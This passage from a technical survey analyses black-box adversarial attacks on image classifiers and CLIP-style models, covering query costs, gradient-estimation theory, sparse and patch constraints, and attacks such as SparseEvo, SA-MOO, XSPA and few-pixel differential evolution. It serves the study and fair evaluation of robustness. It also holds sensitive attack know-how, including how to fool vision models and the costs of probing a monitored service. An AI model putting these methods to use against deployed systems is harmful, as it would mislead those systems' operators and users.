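Wall-clock time also depends on how many queries can run at once. The attack in *GreedyPixel* (2025) tries all eight ways of raising or lowering a pixel's three colour values and evaluates the eight images in parallel. In one comparison it used more queries than a rival attack, BruSLe (1,620 against 1,509), but finished in 37% less time. Population searches have a similar advantage because a graphics processor can score a generation of 300 candidates in a few large batches, whereas PGD must finish each step before starting the next.

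The attacker's own computation takes time too. *EvoGrad* (Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues, 2025) compared CMA-ES with three methods that train a neural network to predict the gradient from the points queried so far. All four methods cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. CMA-ES took 20 minutes and the others took six to seven hours, but CMA-ES altered the image more, with a mean squared change of 0.05 against 0.001 or 0.002 for the others. Running CMA-ES first and then one of the slower methods took three hours and gave a mean squared change of 0.001.

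Some attacks do most of their computation before the first query. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains its attack on ImageNet for 100 epochs, then reports targeted success on 64.05% of images against the vision transformer DeiT-Base, with about 60 queries per image. The training is worthwhile for someone who plans to attack thousands of images through a monitored service, but probably not for someone who needs only one.

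If a service charged one cent per query, a search with 30,000 queries would cost $300 per image, and the operator might notice the traffic. A gradient attack on a downloaded model requires only computing time.

### How the number of variables weakens a gradient estimate

Suppose NES draws N random directions u_i from a normal distribution in d dimensions, and takes steps so small that the fitness is nearly linear. Let g be the true gradient, scaled to length one. The estimate is then

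$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

The part of the estimate that lies along g has an average length of 1, because each (g·u_i)² averages 1. The rest points in random directions within the other d − 1 dimensions. Averaging over N samples reduces the length of this error to about √((d − 1)/N). The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore

$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/N}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}\qquad\text{when }N\ll d$$

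For 20 directions and a 224 × 224 colour image,

$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{150{,}528}}\approx 0.0115$$

The NES estimate is at an angle of about 89.3 degrees to the gradient, so the two are almost perpendicular. An attack that keeps only the signs, as PGD does, gets the sign of a typical colour value right about 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The estimate takes 40 queries because NES tests each of 20 directions twice, once added to the image and once subtracted from it.

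Such poor estimates can still make progress because the errors of successive steps partly cancel. If the gradient stayed the same for 300 steps of 20 directions each, the total movement would have a cosine of about 0.20 with the gradient and would use 12,000 queries. Reaching 0.5 would take about 50,000 directions, or 100,000 queries.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe a variant that uses fewer queries. It queries the current image once and then one shifted image per direction, which makes m + 1 queries for m directions. In their theoretical analysis, however, they count each step as a single query. Comparing such figures with the query count of an evolutionary attack requires knowing how the queries were counted.

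An attacker who sees only labels can estimate a gradient almost as well as one who sees scores, but only at the boundary between two classes, where a small change can flip the label. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, proved that B orthogonal directions at the boundary give an estimate whose expected cosine with the true gradient is c√(B/d), where c lies between 0.64 and 1. For 100 queries on a 224 × 224 image, they calculated a cosine of about 0.02, compared with 0.026 for 100 directions with scores. The attacker also needs further queries to bring the image back to the boundary after every step.

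Optimization theory has a similar worst-case penalty. For convex functions with bounded slopes, a gradient method can get within order 1/√d of the minimum value using about d gradients. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, proved that a deterministic method using only exact function values needs at least order d²/log d evaluations to get as close. Kerger credits the proof to an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, and verified it in the proof checker Lean. The result does not predict how many queries a real attack needs, because a classifier's loss is not convex, evolutionary searches use randomness, and an attacker can stop at the first misclassified image without finding a minimum.

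Noisy scores widen the gap between searches that use function values and those that use gradients. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied smooth, strongly convex functions, which curve upwards in every direction. With noisy function values, the error after T evaluations shrinks no faster than 1/√T, whereas with noisy gradients it can shrink as 1/T. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many noisy values but ten times as many noisy gradients. They also found that noisy comparisons between two points give the same rate in T as noisy values. A search that uses only rankings may therefore lose little when a model's scores vary from query to query.

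### What a ranking can tell a search

Many population searches never use the size of a fitness difference. Differential evolution only checks whether a child beats its parent, and CMA-ES only ranks its candidates. Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, derived a minimum cost for all such methods by counting. A comparison has two possible results, so n comparisons can lead a search to at most 2ⁿ different answers. To locate a point within a distance e in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length one, the search must be able to give about (1/e)^d different answers. Hence

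$$n\;\ge\; d\log_2\frac1e+\log_2(1-\delta)$$

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The last term hardly matters, since even a 50% chance of failure saves only one comparison.

The same count applies to particular perturbations. If exactly one of the 2^150,528 patterns of plus and minus ε over the 150,528 colour values were the best, finding it reliably would take about 150,528 comparisons. A one-pixel perturbation has 224 × 224 possible positions and 256³ possible colours, so identifying one would take at least 40 comparisons.

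The bound depends on three assumptions:

- The optimum could be anywhere in the search space, so the attacker has no useful prior knowledge.
- The search must reach the required precision, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every fitness function in the family.
- The search uses the fitness only through comparisons. NES and GenAttack use the values themselves, so the bound does not apply to them. It does not apply to gradient methods either, since a gradient can carry far more than one bit.

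How much information a search gains from a large population depends on how much of the ranking it uses. Keeping the best half of 300 candidates provides fewer than 300 bits, or less than one per query. A full ranking of the 300 provides up to log₂(300!), about 2,040 bits, or nearly seven per query. By this measure, according to *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016), CMA-ES makes almost the fullest use of its evaluations among comparison-based methods that ignore earlier generations. A search that keeps only the best new candidate gains much less from a large population, because its speed-up from parallel evaluation is at most logarithmic, as Teytaud and Gelly point out. A generation of 1,000 candidates would yield about ten bits for 1,000 queries.

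A more specific limit applies to the simplest evolution strategy, which mutates one candidate and keeps the better of the original and the mutant. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) shows that, with d variables, the distance to the optimum cannot shrink faster, on average, than by a factor of e^(−1/d) per step. For 150,528 variables, halving the distance would take at least 104,000 queries.

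Published attacks often succeed with far fewer queries, because they need only an image that fools the model, not the best one. If successful perturbations filled a share v of the allowed space but could lie anywhere in it, the counting argument would give a lower bound of only about log₂(1/v) comparisons. For a share of one in a million, that is 20 comparisons, while blind guessing would take about a million tries. Where an attack falls in this wide range depends on how well its search exploits the structure of the model.

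### When most of the variables do not matter

A search has low effective dimension if a few combinations of variables account for most of the change in fitness. For example, neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, so a smooth pattern described by a few thousand numbers may produce much of the change in fitness that 150,528 separate values could.

Li and colleagues measured the benefit by drawing their random directions from a smaller space, such as small noise images that they enlarged to full size. If the space has n dimensions and contains a share ρ of the gradient's length, the expected cosine becomes

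$$c\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

With a sixteenth of the original dimensions, they found that ρ could reach 0.5. They put the cosine at about 0.06, but their formula gives about 0.04, twice the full-space figure. That is still a useful gain, because doubling the cosine in the full space would take four times as many queries. A randomly chosen smaller space brings no benefit, because it contains so little of the gradient that the loss cancels the gain from having fewer dimensions.

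Sparsity is another form of low effective dimension. *Gradient Compressed Sensing* (2024) bounds the number of queries in terms of the number of large entries in the gradient, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels. Limiting the attack has a similar effect. A one-pixel candidate has five variables regardless of the size of the image, although changing one pixel may not be enough for the attack to succeed.

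CMA-ES benefits especially from having fewer variables. When Kfir and colleagues tested it on a standard set of synthetic functions, its success rate fell above 40 dimensions, even in a version that searched only a region around the current best point. CMA-ES performed best on small budgets, but two of the gradient-learning methods overtook all the others at around 8,000 evaluations. Two papers with different query limits could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same algorithms.

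### Query counts on image classifiers, 2018 to 2025

The best-known figures in favour of evolutionary attacks date from 2018, when Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO on targeted attacks:

| Images | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
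| ImageNet (Inception-v3) | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

The medians cover only successful attacks. ZOO succeeded on 18 of 100 ImageNet images, so the ratio of about 236 to 1 probably understates GenAttack's advantage.

ZOO was a weak baseline, however. Estimating every slope for Inception-v3's 299 × 299 images would take 536,406 queries, at two per colour value. ZOO avoids this by updating only some values at each step, but each query still yields very little information. *AutoZOOM* (2018) replaced this procedure with an average over random directions, and other researchers developed an NES attack in the same year. Alzantot and colleagues list median counts of 13,099 for AutoZOOM and 14,737 for NES on Inception-v3, so GenAttack needed only 25% fewer queries than NES. AutoZOOM's count is hard to compare because its largest change to any pixel value was 0.75, against 0.05 for GenAttack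 and NES.

Even the 25% may not be due to evolution. Without the smaller noise image and the adaptive mutation settings, GenAttack needed a median of 97,493 queries, nearly seven times as many as NES. Alzantot and colleagues did not test NES with a smaller noise image, so their figures cannot show which method would need fewer queries if both used one. They also found that larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries, so they chose a population of six.

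The table also includes a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which succeeded on every image. It lists no query count for this attack, because the number of queries does not matter to an attacker who has the weights. The paper does not give the number of gradient steps either, so readers cannot tell how much computation the gradients saved.

Later benchmarks are more careful but address different questions. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested black-box attacks against nine defences for ImageNet models and found that simple adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial images, was enough to stop most of the leading attacks. A low query count on an undefended classifier is therefore poor evidence of how well an attack works against a defended one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks. The strongest attacks were not always the most efficient,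 and one very fast attack, VFGA, was much less successful on more complex models. Results also varied considerably with the code library that supplied the attack, so an evolutionary search may appear to beat gradient-based attacks only because the implementation it was compared with was weak.

### Mutation size and random sampling on CLIP

*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that appears to favour random sampling over mutation. The experiment used 300 images, a CLIP model that chose among ten captions, and L-infinity budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Three procedures each ran five times on every image, for 3,000 steps per run. Two repeatedly mutated the current perturbation, with noise of 2% or 10% of the budget. The third drew a new, independent perturbation from the whole budget at every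 step.

Xu and colleagues measured the relaxation time, which is roughly the number of steps a procedure takes before its position barely depends on where it was earlier. It was about 39 steps for small mutations, 20 for medium ones and 1 for independent samples. They also compared the share of visited perturbations that fooled CLIP with the share that would do so under uniform random sampling, which they estimated at 6.7% for the smaller budget and 9.4% for the larger. The two shares differed by about 0.5 percentage points for small mutations, 0.1 for medium ones and 0.01 or less for independent samples.

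Neither measure shows which procedure is the better attack. The walks accepted every mutation without using CLIP's answers, so they lacked the selection that makes a search evolutionary. Independent sampling was bound to do well on the second measure, because that measure scores agreement with uniform sampling. A good attack would find fooling perturbations much more often than uniform sampling does, and so would score worse. Every gap was also smaller than its standard error. Xu and colleagues say the comparison does not show that uniform sampling is the best strategy in general.

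The uniform rates also provide a baseline for attacks. If random noise within 8/255 fools a ten-caption CLIP classifier 6.7% of the time, an untargeted attack at that budget has to do better than a few dozen random guesses. How much better is unclear because the 6.7% is an average over images. Almost any noise may fool the classifier on a few images, while none may fool it on others.

### What a fair comparison needs

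Comparing PGD, which uses the model's weights, with an evolutionary search that uses only scores mostly measures the benefit of having the weights. A test of the search method itself should give both methods the same access. It could compare evolution with NES or Square Attack under score access, or give both PGD and evolution the gradients and check whether a population improves the results.

When both attacks run on the experimenter's own copy of the model, forward passes are a reasonable unit for comparing them at equal total computation. At three forward passes per gradient step, the 30,000 queries that Botocan and colleagues allowed are equivalent to 10,000 gradient steps. The total should include the computation for any training beforehand and for fitting any networks during the attack. For an attack on a commercial service, queries are the better unit, but experimenters should report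 the computation too.

An evolutionary search should be compared with two simpler searches that use the same perturbation budget, the same description of candidates and the same number of queries. The first makes independent random guesses, which shows how easy the task is. The second changes one candidate at random and keeps improvements, which shows whether the population helps. Without both controls, an experimenter might credit crossover or a large population with a success that almost any search would have had.

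An evolutionary search starts from many points, so comparing it with a single run of PGD, the gradient attack, is unfair. Those 10,000 gradient steps would allow 200 PGD runs of 50 steps, each from a different random start, with the best result counting. Restarts added little in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, where every pixel could change slightly. They may matter more when an attack can change only a few pixels, because a gradient method can get stuck with a poor choice of positions.

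**Failures in the average.** An attack that gives up on hard images looks cheap if the authors average only its successes. Suppose two attacks each try 100 images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 95 |
| Queries per success | 500 | 2,000 |
| Queries spent on failures | 800,000 | 50,000 |
| Total queries | 810,000 | 240,000 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 40,500 | about 2,530 |

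Attack A is four times as efficient by the usual measure, which leaves out failed attacks, but it needs sixteen times as many queries per success when they are counted. A graph of the success rate against the number of queries is better still, because it shows which attack succeeds more often at each number of queries and does not depend on the choice of query limit.

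## Limiting where and how much an image may change

Searching over all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph takes a lot of computation, so many attackers let only part of the image change. The restrictions vary, and two attacks called "sparse" may follow quite different rules.

### Five kinds of limit

A region constraint decides which pixels may change. Attackers usually write it with a mask M, a grid that holds a one for each pixel that may change and a zero for every other pixel. The altered image is then

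$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\big(x+M\odot\delta,\;0,\;1\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel and the clipping keeps every colour value valid. The first four limits below restrict the mask, and the last restricts the size of the change.

- A limit on the number of pixels (an L0 budget) allows any mask with at most k ones. The search chooses the positions.
- A fixed shape sets the mask before the search starts, without regard to what the image shows. An X across the picture is one example, and a frame around its edge is another.
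- A free-moving patch has a fixed size and outline, but the search chooses where to put it. The rows, columns and diagonals that Botocan and colleagues test also work this way.
- An object mask covers one object or the box around it, so it differs from image to image. Lin and colleagues use the box.
- A limit on the change to each pixel (an L-infinity budget) allows changes anywhere, as long as no colour value moves by more than epsilon.

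A perturbation can satisfy one of these limits and break the others. Take a 224 × 224 photograph of a black dog on a lawn:

| Perturbation | At most 16 pixels | Only on an X along the diagonals | Inside one 4 × 4 patch | Only on the dog | At most 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 white pixels scattered over the dog, off the diagonals | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| A white 4 × 4 square on the grass, off the diagonals | yes | no | yes | no | no |
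| White pixels along both diagonals | no | yes | no | no | no |
| A change of 4/255 to every pixel of the dog | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| A change of 4/255 to every pixel | no | no | no | no | yes |

Some papers limit how many pixels may change, and others limit how many colour values may change. Each pixel has three colour values, so a limit of 50 pixels allows up to 150 altered values. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of limit with a random search that uses the model's scores. After at most 10,000 queries per image, the classifier VGG was wrong on 98.2% of ImageNet images when the search could alter 50 pixels, and on 92.8% when it could alter 50 colour values.

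### Encoding, projection and penalties

An attacker can enforce a limit by encoding candidates so that they cannot exceed it. For example, a list of sixteen positions and colours can alter at most sixteen pixels. For a patch, the list holds one position and the colours of the pixels inside it. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) mentions earlier work in which researchers evolved lines and curves.

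With a good encoding, the search never queries a candidate that breaks the limit, but mutation and crossover have to fit the encoding. Croce and colleagues store a set of pixels and mutate it by replacing some of them with the same number of new ones, which keeps the total fixed. Differential evolution on a plain list of pixels has a less obvious problem, which is that the order of the list affects the search but not the image. Sixteen pixels can be listed in about 21 trillion orders that all describe the same image, yet the search subtracts the third pixel of one candidate from the third pixel of another, even though the two may be unrelated. This problem doesn't arise when each candidate encodes a single patch position, because the search always subtracts one patch position from another.

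Projection lets mutation and crossover produce anything and then moves the result back inside the limit, as PGD does after each step. For a mask combined with an L-infinity budget, projection clips each value and sets every change outside the mask to zero. A child that takes each value from one parent or averages the two stays within these limits if both parents do, so only mutation can leave the allowed set. When it does, clipping cancels part of the mutation.

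Projection works less well for a pixel limit. If two candidates each alter sixteen pixels, with none in common, their average alters 32 pixels, all at half strength. Keeping only the sixteen largest changes discards half of them and leaves the rest too weak. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, found a similar difficulty when they added a projection to HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels and normally alters the whole image. After 20,000 queries on pairs of CIFAR-10 images, it still altered 94% of the pixels on average, against 2.5% for their own evolutionary attack. Each projection used many queries to find how many pixels it could keep, and the next step altered the whole image again. However, as they describe it, the projection keeps the pixels that differ least from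 the original, which is the reverse of the usual rule. If their code does the same, the test put projection at an unnecessary disadvantage.

A penalty leaves mutation and crossover alone and subtracts something from the fitness of any candidate that breaks the limit:

$$\varphi_{\text{penalized}}=\varphi-\lambda\,\max(0,\;\|\delta\|_0-k)$$

Suppose the limit is 16 pixels and the penalty is λ for each pixel over it. Candidate A has a fitness of −0.13 but alters 20 pixels, while candidate B has −0.20 and alters 16. A scores −0.17 at λ = 0.01, which beats B, but −0.33 at λ = 0.05, which does not. A small λ may therefore leave the final image over the limit, while a large one removes candidates that might have led to better images within it. The search also uses queries on images that the attacker could never use. Penalties suit preferences, such as faint colours or smooth changes, better than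 strict limits.

### Fewer variables, fewer solutions

The constraint and its encoding determine how many numbers the search must choose. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the counts are:

| Constraint | Calculation | Numbers per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 patch, free to move | 2 + 16 × 3 | 50 |
| 16 free pixels | 16 × 5 | 80 |
| 20 × 20 patch, free to move | 2 + 400 × 3 | 1,202 |
| X covering 1.76% of the image | 883 × 3 | 2,649 |
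| Object in a 100 × 100 box | 10,000 × 3 | 30,000 |
| Every pixel | 50,176 × 3 | 150,528 |

An L-infinity limit leaves these counts as they are and only narrows the range of each number.

The searches in the first two rows differ enormously in how many positions they can try, although the rows look alike. A 4 × 4 patch fits in 48,841 places, while there are about 8 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose sixteen pixels. A few thousand queries can cover the patch positions fairly well but not the pixel sets, so a search over pixel sets must rely on many of them working.

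Every 4 × 4 patch is also a set of sixteen pixels, so if some patch fools the model, some set of sixteen pixels does too. The reverse need not hold. In general, if every perturbation in a set A also belongs to a larger set B, then

$$\max_{\delta\in A}\varphi(\delta)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in B}\varphi(\delta)$$

Tightening the region can lower the best possible fitness but never raise it. If the best fitness falls below zero, no perturbation in the region fools the model, so neither a better algorithm nor more queries can help.

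Experiments by Croce and colleagues show how much the shape can matter. A 20 × 20 patch covers eight times as many pixels as their 50-pixel budget, yet it fooled VGG on only 87.8% of images and the classifier ResNet-50 on 79.5%. With 50 pixels placed anywhere in the image, the two classifiers were wrong on 98.2% and 95.8%. These last two figures include images that the classifiers got wrong before the attack, but this cannot explain the gap. Without those images, the 50-pixel attack still fooled ResNet-50 on about 94.5%.

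A failed search doesn't prove that the region contains no solution. With white-box access, a gradient-based attack found working 20 × 20 patches for 98.3% of images on VGG, so the random search had failed on at least a tenth of the images for which a patch existed. On ResNet-50, the gradient-based attack succeeded on only 82.2% of images. Most of the remaining images may have no working patch, although both methods may have missed some.

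For 50 free pixels, the order was reversed. PGD₀, a version of PGD that keeps only the largest changes, left VGG wrong on 87.0% of images and ResNet-50 on 81.2%, well below the random search. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD₀'s poor results to the fact that a small step along the gradient cannot exchange one pixel for another. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both PGD₀ and σ-zero, a newer gradient-based attack that replaces the pixel count with a smooth approximation. At a sparsity of 0.001, or about 50 pixels, σ-zero succeeded on every image against both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, while PGD₀ succeeded on 74.0% and 46.5%. The 2020 result therefore reflects a weakness of PGD₀ more than a weakness of gradient-based attacks in general.

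A search for free pixels can still succeed because it doesn't need the best ones. Croce and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with d inputs that are either on or off. They showed that a random search expects to find k inputs, all among the m most damaging, in fewer than

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}$$

queries. With d = 50,176, k = 50 and m = 5,000, that is just under 3,000 queries, far fewer than it would take to test each input once. A neural network is not linear, so the figure is only a rough guide.

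Coarser units make the search even easier. *Sparse Black-Box Multimodal Attack for Vision-Language Adversary Generation* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) divides the image into fixed 20 × 20 squares and replaces the most influential ones with black, white or a black-and-white pattern. The attack is greedy and has no population. Against a CLIP-based classifier of tweets with pictures, it succeeded on 82.5% of examples in one dataset with an average of 388 queries, compared with 70.7% and 914 queries for Sparse-RS. Some of this advantage may come from also replacing words in the tweets, which Sparse-RS cannot do.

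### SparseEvo: choosing pixels from labels alone

Vo and colleagues designed SparseEvo in 2022 for attacks on classifiers that return only a label. Altering a few pixels usually doesn't change the label, so a search that starts from the original image has almost no information to guide it. SparseEvo therefore starts from an image that already has the desired label and gradually restores the original.

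For a targeted attack, the starting image is a photograph of the target class, for example a street sign when the original shows a traffic light. Each candidate is a mask v with one bit per pixel. A one takes the pixel from the street sign and a zero takes it from the traffic light:

$$\tilde x_i=(1-v_i)\,x_i+v_i\,x'_i$$

Colour is not part of the search, which reduces the problem to 50,176 bits. An untargeted attack starts from the original image with enough random black and white specks added to make the classifier mislabel it.

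SparseEvo keeps ten masks. Each starts with zeros at about 200 randomly chosen pixels, and the resulting image still gets the desired label. The search minimizes a fitness value, the L2 distance to the original image (the square root of the summed squared colour differences). If the label is wrong, the fitness is infinite.

To make a child, the search picks two masks at random and takes each bit from one or the other. It then compares the result with the best mask and keeps a one only where both have a one. With six pixels, this might give:

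| Step | Mask |
|---|---|
| Best mask | 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Mixture of two others | 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Ones in both | 1 0 1 0 1 1 |
| After mutation | 1 0 1 0 0 1 |

Mutation changes a small share of the mask's remaining 1s to 0s and never changes a 0 to a 1. On ImageNet, the share is 0.1% in targeted attacks and 0.4% in untargeted attacks. Evaluating the child mask takes one query, and the child replaces the worst mask if its fitness is better.

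These rules make SparseEvo a largely greedy search. The child's ones are a subset of the best mask's ones, so the child can't be farther from the original image. Any child that keeps the desired label therefore becomes the new best mask or ties with it, and once the best mask restores a pixel, that pixel stays restored. The rest of the population only influences which pixels are restored together. This fits the finding by Vo and colleagues that population size had little effect in tests on CIFAR-10, while the mutation rate mattered more.

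On ResNet-50, SparseEvo's untargeted attacks altered a median of about 40 pixels within 2,000 queries. Its targeted attacks altered about 2,560 pixels after 10,000 queries and 380 after 20,000. PGD₀, which had white-box access, altered about 310. Pointwise, an older label-only attack that restores one colour value at a time, had barely changed the starting image after 20,000 queries. Vo and colleagues also tried a faster version that restores several values per query, but at best it left 35% of the image altered, compared with 1% for SparseEvo. However, Pointwise restores values in groups of fixed size, while SparseEvo restores fewer pixels at a time as the mask shrinks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SparseEvo's population.

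When Zhou and colleagues reran SparseEvo on ResNet-50 in 2026, the targeted median was 0.70% of the image, close to the 0.76% in the original paper. The untargeted median was 0.23%, nearly three times the original 0.08%. The two teams used different samples of 200 images, which may account for some of the difference.

Their own attack, RLGPA, also restores pixels from a starting image, but it uses reinforcement learning to decide which pixels to try and how many at once. After 20,000 queries, its median for targeted attacks was 0.34%, about half of SparseEvo's. The gap may be smaller than it looks because Zhou and colleagues count colour values rather than pixels. RLGPA can restore one colour channel of a pixel and leave the other two altered, whereas SparseEvo always restores whole pixels. RLGPA also does badly with few queries. With 1,000 per image on CIFAR-10, it met the sparsity threshold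 on 24% of images, compared with 90% for SparseEvo. The learning may not be responsible for RLGPA's success, since a fixed rule that favours pixels from previously successful restorations did about as well as the learned schedule.

Zhou and colleagues leave attacks that see scores out of their query comparison, because a list of scores contains much more information than a label. For the same reason, SparseEvo's 2,000 queries can't be compared directly with the query count of a few-pixel attack that sees probabilities.

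### Minimizing the number and size of changes together

An attack that limits only the number of changed pixels tends to give them conspicuous colours. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, tried to reduce both the number and the size of the changes while attacking classifiers whose output scores were available. Their attack, SA-MOO, starts with 150 pixels on ImageNet and changes each colour channel by −1, 0 or 1, which on a scale from 0 to 1 sets the value to its minimum, leaves it alone or sets it to its maximum. Setting more of these changes to 0 reduces both their number and their L2 norm, so the search only needs to minimize the norm alongside the attack loss.

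Crossover exchanges pixels that one candidate has and the other lacks, along with their colours. Mutation replaces some pixels with new ones. Both keep the size of the set constant, although a pixel drops out of the perturbation if all its channels are 0. To compare two candidates, the search applies these rules:

- If only one fools the classifier, that one wins.
- If both do, the one with the smaller L2 norm wins.
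- If neither does, the one with the lower attack loss wins.

A conventional multi-objective search keeps a range of compromises, including very faint perturbations that don't fool the model. These rules instead rank any two candidates unless they tie, so SA-MOO in effect optimizes for one goal and then the other. In targeted attacks on a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, with and without a defence that adds random noise, SA-MOO succeeded on 83% to 87% of attempts with these rules and on only 8% to 9% with the conventional comparison.

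On ImageNet, Williams and Li allowed 5,000 queries for each untargeted attack. SA-MOO fooled ResNet-50 on 97.6% of images, altering an average of 131 pixels. Sparse-RS, which they adapted to the same rules, reached 96.9% with 134 pixels. The methods differed more in the size of their changes, with SA-MOO's L2 figure about a third lower. The paper gives that figure as 38.9, which is probably the squared norm, because changing 131 pixels cannot produce an L2 norm above 20.

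The results give little support for using large populations or crossover. SA-MOO keeps only two candidates, and removing crossover made no difference to its performance. Williams and Li explain that the two candidates soon become alike, so the search relies on mutation.

### An X across the picture

SparseEvo and SA-MOO choose pixels to suit each image. Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, instead tested whether an attack on vision-language models can succeed by changing only pixels chosen in advance. Their mask is an X made of two diagonal lines. By default, it covers about 1.76% of a 224 × 224 image. Later tests use 384 × 384 images and a mask of 1,532 pixels, or 1.04% of the image.

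XSPA uses gradients instead of evolutionary search. It starts with no perturbation and takes 100 gradient steps on a CLIP model to which the attacker has white-box access. The loss either lowers the correct class's score relative to the others or raises the score of a chosen class. Other terms move the image embedding towards false descriptions and away from true ones, and penalize large spikes and abrupt changes along the lines. Before each step, the attack randomly resizes and pads the image to make the perturbation less dependent on exact pixel positions. Each update follows the sign of a running average of the gradients. A projection then removes any change outside the X and caps the rest at an epsilon of 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, so the thin lines may not be faint.

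On 300 photographs from the COCO dataset, zero-shot accuracy fell from 97% to 30% on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and from 93% to 41% on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Two other CLIP-style encoders fell from 98% to about 60%. Hu and colleagues also used the altered images as transfer attacks on six models that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4 scored the captions for accuracy, and the scores fell from 70.2 to 11.6 for OpenFlamingo but only from 75.0 to 59.0 for one version of BLIP-2. The caption scores are less reliable than the zero-shot accuracy figures, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately when they scored the same captions.

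The X is not an especially good place to attack. Hu and colleagues tested a second attack with the same 1,532-pixel budget, epsilon and number of steps, but let it change the pixels with the largest gradients on the original image. It reached the chosen class on 94.4% of images, against 83.4% for the X. Moving or rotating the X made little difference, while thicker or denser lines raised the success rate sharply. The X did have the highest untargeted success rate of seven fixed shapes with the same number of pixels. The tests suggest that CLIP is vulnerable in so many places that an attacker doesn't need to choose among them carefully, at least with gradients and more than a thousand pixels. They don't show how many queries an evolutionary search would need to fill the same X.

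Changing the CLIP label was also much easier than controlling what other models write. Hu and colleagues selected 214 images for which they could check whether the label, the caption and the answers to questions matched chosen false targets. XSPA produced the target label on 177 of them, at least one target answer on nine, and a caption naming the target category on none.

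## Few-pixel attacks on CLIP and similar models

The X-shaped attack used gradients and changed more than a thousand pixels. Botocan and colleagues had already tried, in July 2024, to fool CLIP and similar models by changing at most sixteen pixels without gradients, using the version of differential evolution described earlier. They compared different placements of the same few pixels across several multimodal models. The two closest later experiments, from 2026, change either the perturbation or the search, so they extend the study but do not replicate it.

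### Six models and six placements

Botocan and colleagues attacked four multimodal models. CLIP-B/32, AltCLIP and GroupViT use vision transformers as image encoders, while ALIGN uses EfficientNet, a convolutional network. For comparison, they also attacked ResNet-50 and VAN-base, two convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. The multimodal models were not trained on ImageNet and chose among 1,000 captions, one per class.

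The attack could change 4, 9 or 16 pixels to any colour, and it had six versions. In the sparse version, the pixels could be anywhere in the image. In the other five, they had to form a row, a column, one of two diagonals or a square, and the search chose the shape's position and each pixel's colour. The tests used 100 images that the model had classified correctly. For each image, the search ran for 100 generations with a population of 300, or up to 30,000 queries.

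Each placement had a random control with the same number of candidates. The control drew every candidate from the distribution used for the first generation, so good results did not influence later candidates.

### Scattered pixels and squares

With 16 pixels and a chosen target class, these placements worked best:

| Model | Image encoder | Accuracy before the attack | Best placement | Targeted success |
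|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | Convolutional | 54% | Square | 74% |
| CLIP-B/32 | Vision transformer | 56% | Scattered | 68% |
| GroupViT | Vision transformer | 32% | Scattered | Over 55% |
| AltCLIP | Vision transformer | 70% | Square, narrowly | Almost 50% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 81% | Scattered | At most 45% |
| VAN-base | Convolutional | 80% | Scattered | 25% |

On CLIP, changing scattered pixels succeeded on 50% of images with 4 pixels and 68% with 16, while changing a square of pixels succeeded on 33% and 50%. On AltCLIP, scattered pixels did better with 4 and 9 pixels, and the square matched them at 16. On ALIGN, both succeeded on about 57% of images with 4 pixels, but with 9 pixels the square succeeded on 71% and scattered pixels on 64%.

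Untargeted attacks succeeded more often, by about 25 percentage points on ALIGN, 15 on AltCLIP, 10 on CLIP and GroupViT, and 5 on the two classifiers. ALIGN misclassified 99 of 100 images after the attack changed a square of 4 × 4 pixels, which is 0.019% of the model's 289 × 289 input image.

For every model except ALIGN, the targeted rates are surprisingly close to the untargeted ones, given that a targeted attack has to reach one particular class out of 999. Botocan and colleagues do not say how they chose the targets. If they picked classes the model already scored highly, such as a similar breed of dog, their targeted attacks were much easier than attacks on random targets would be.

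### How much evolution added

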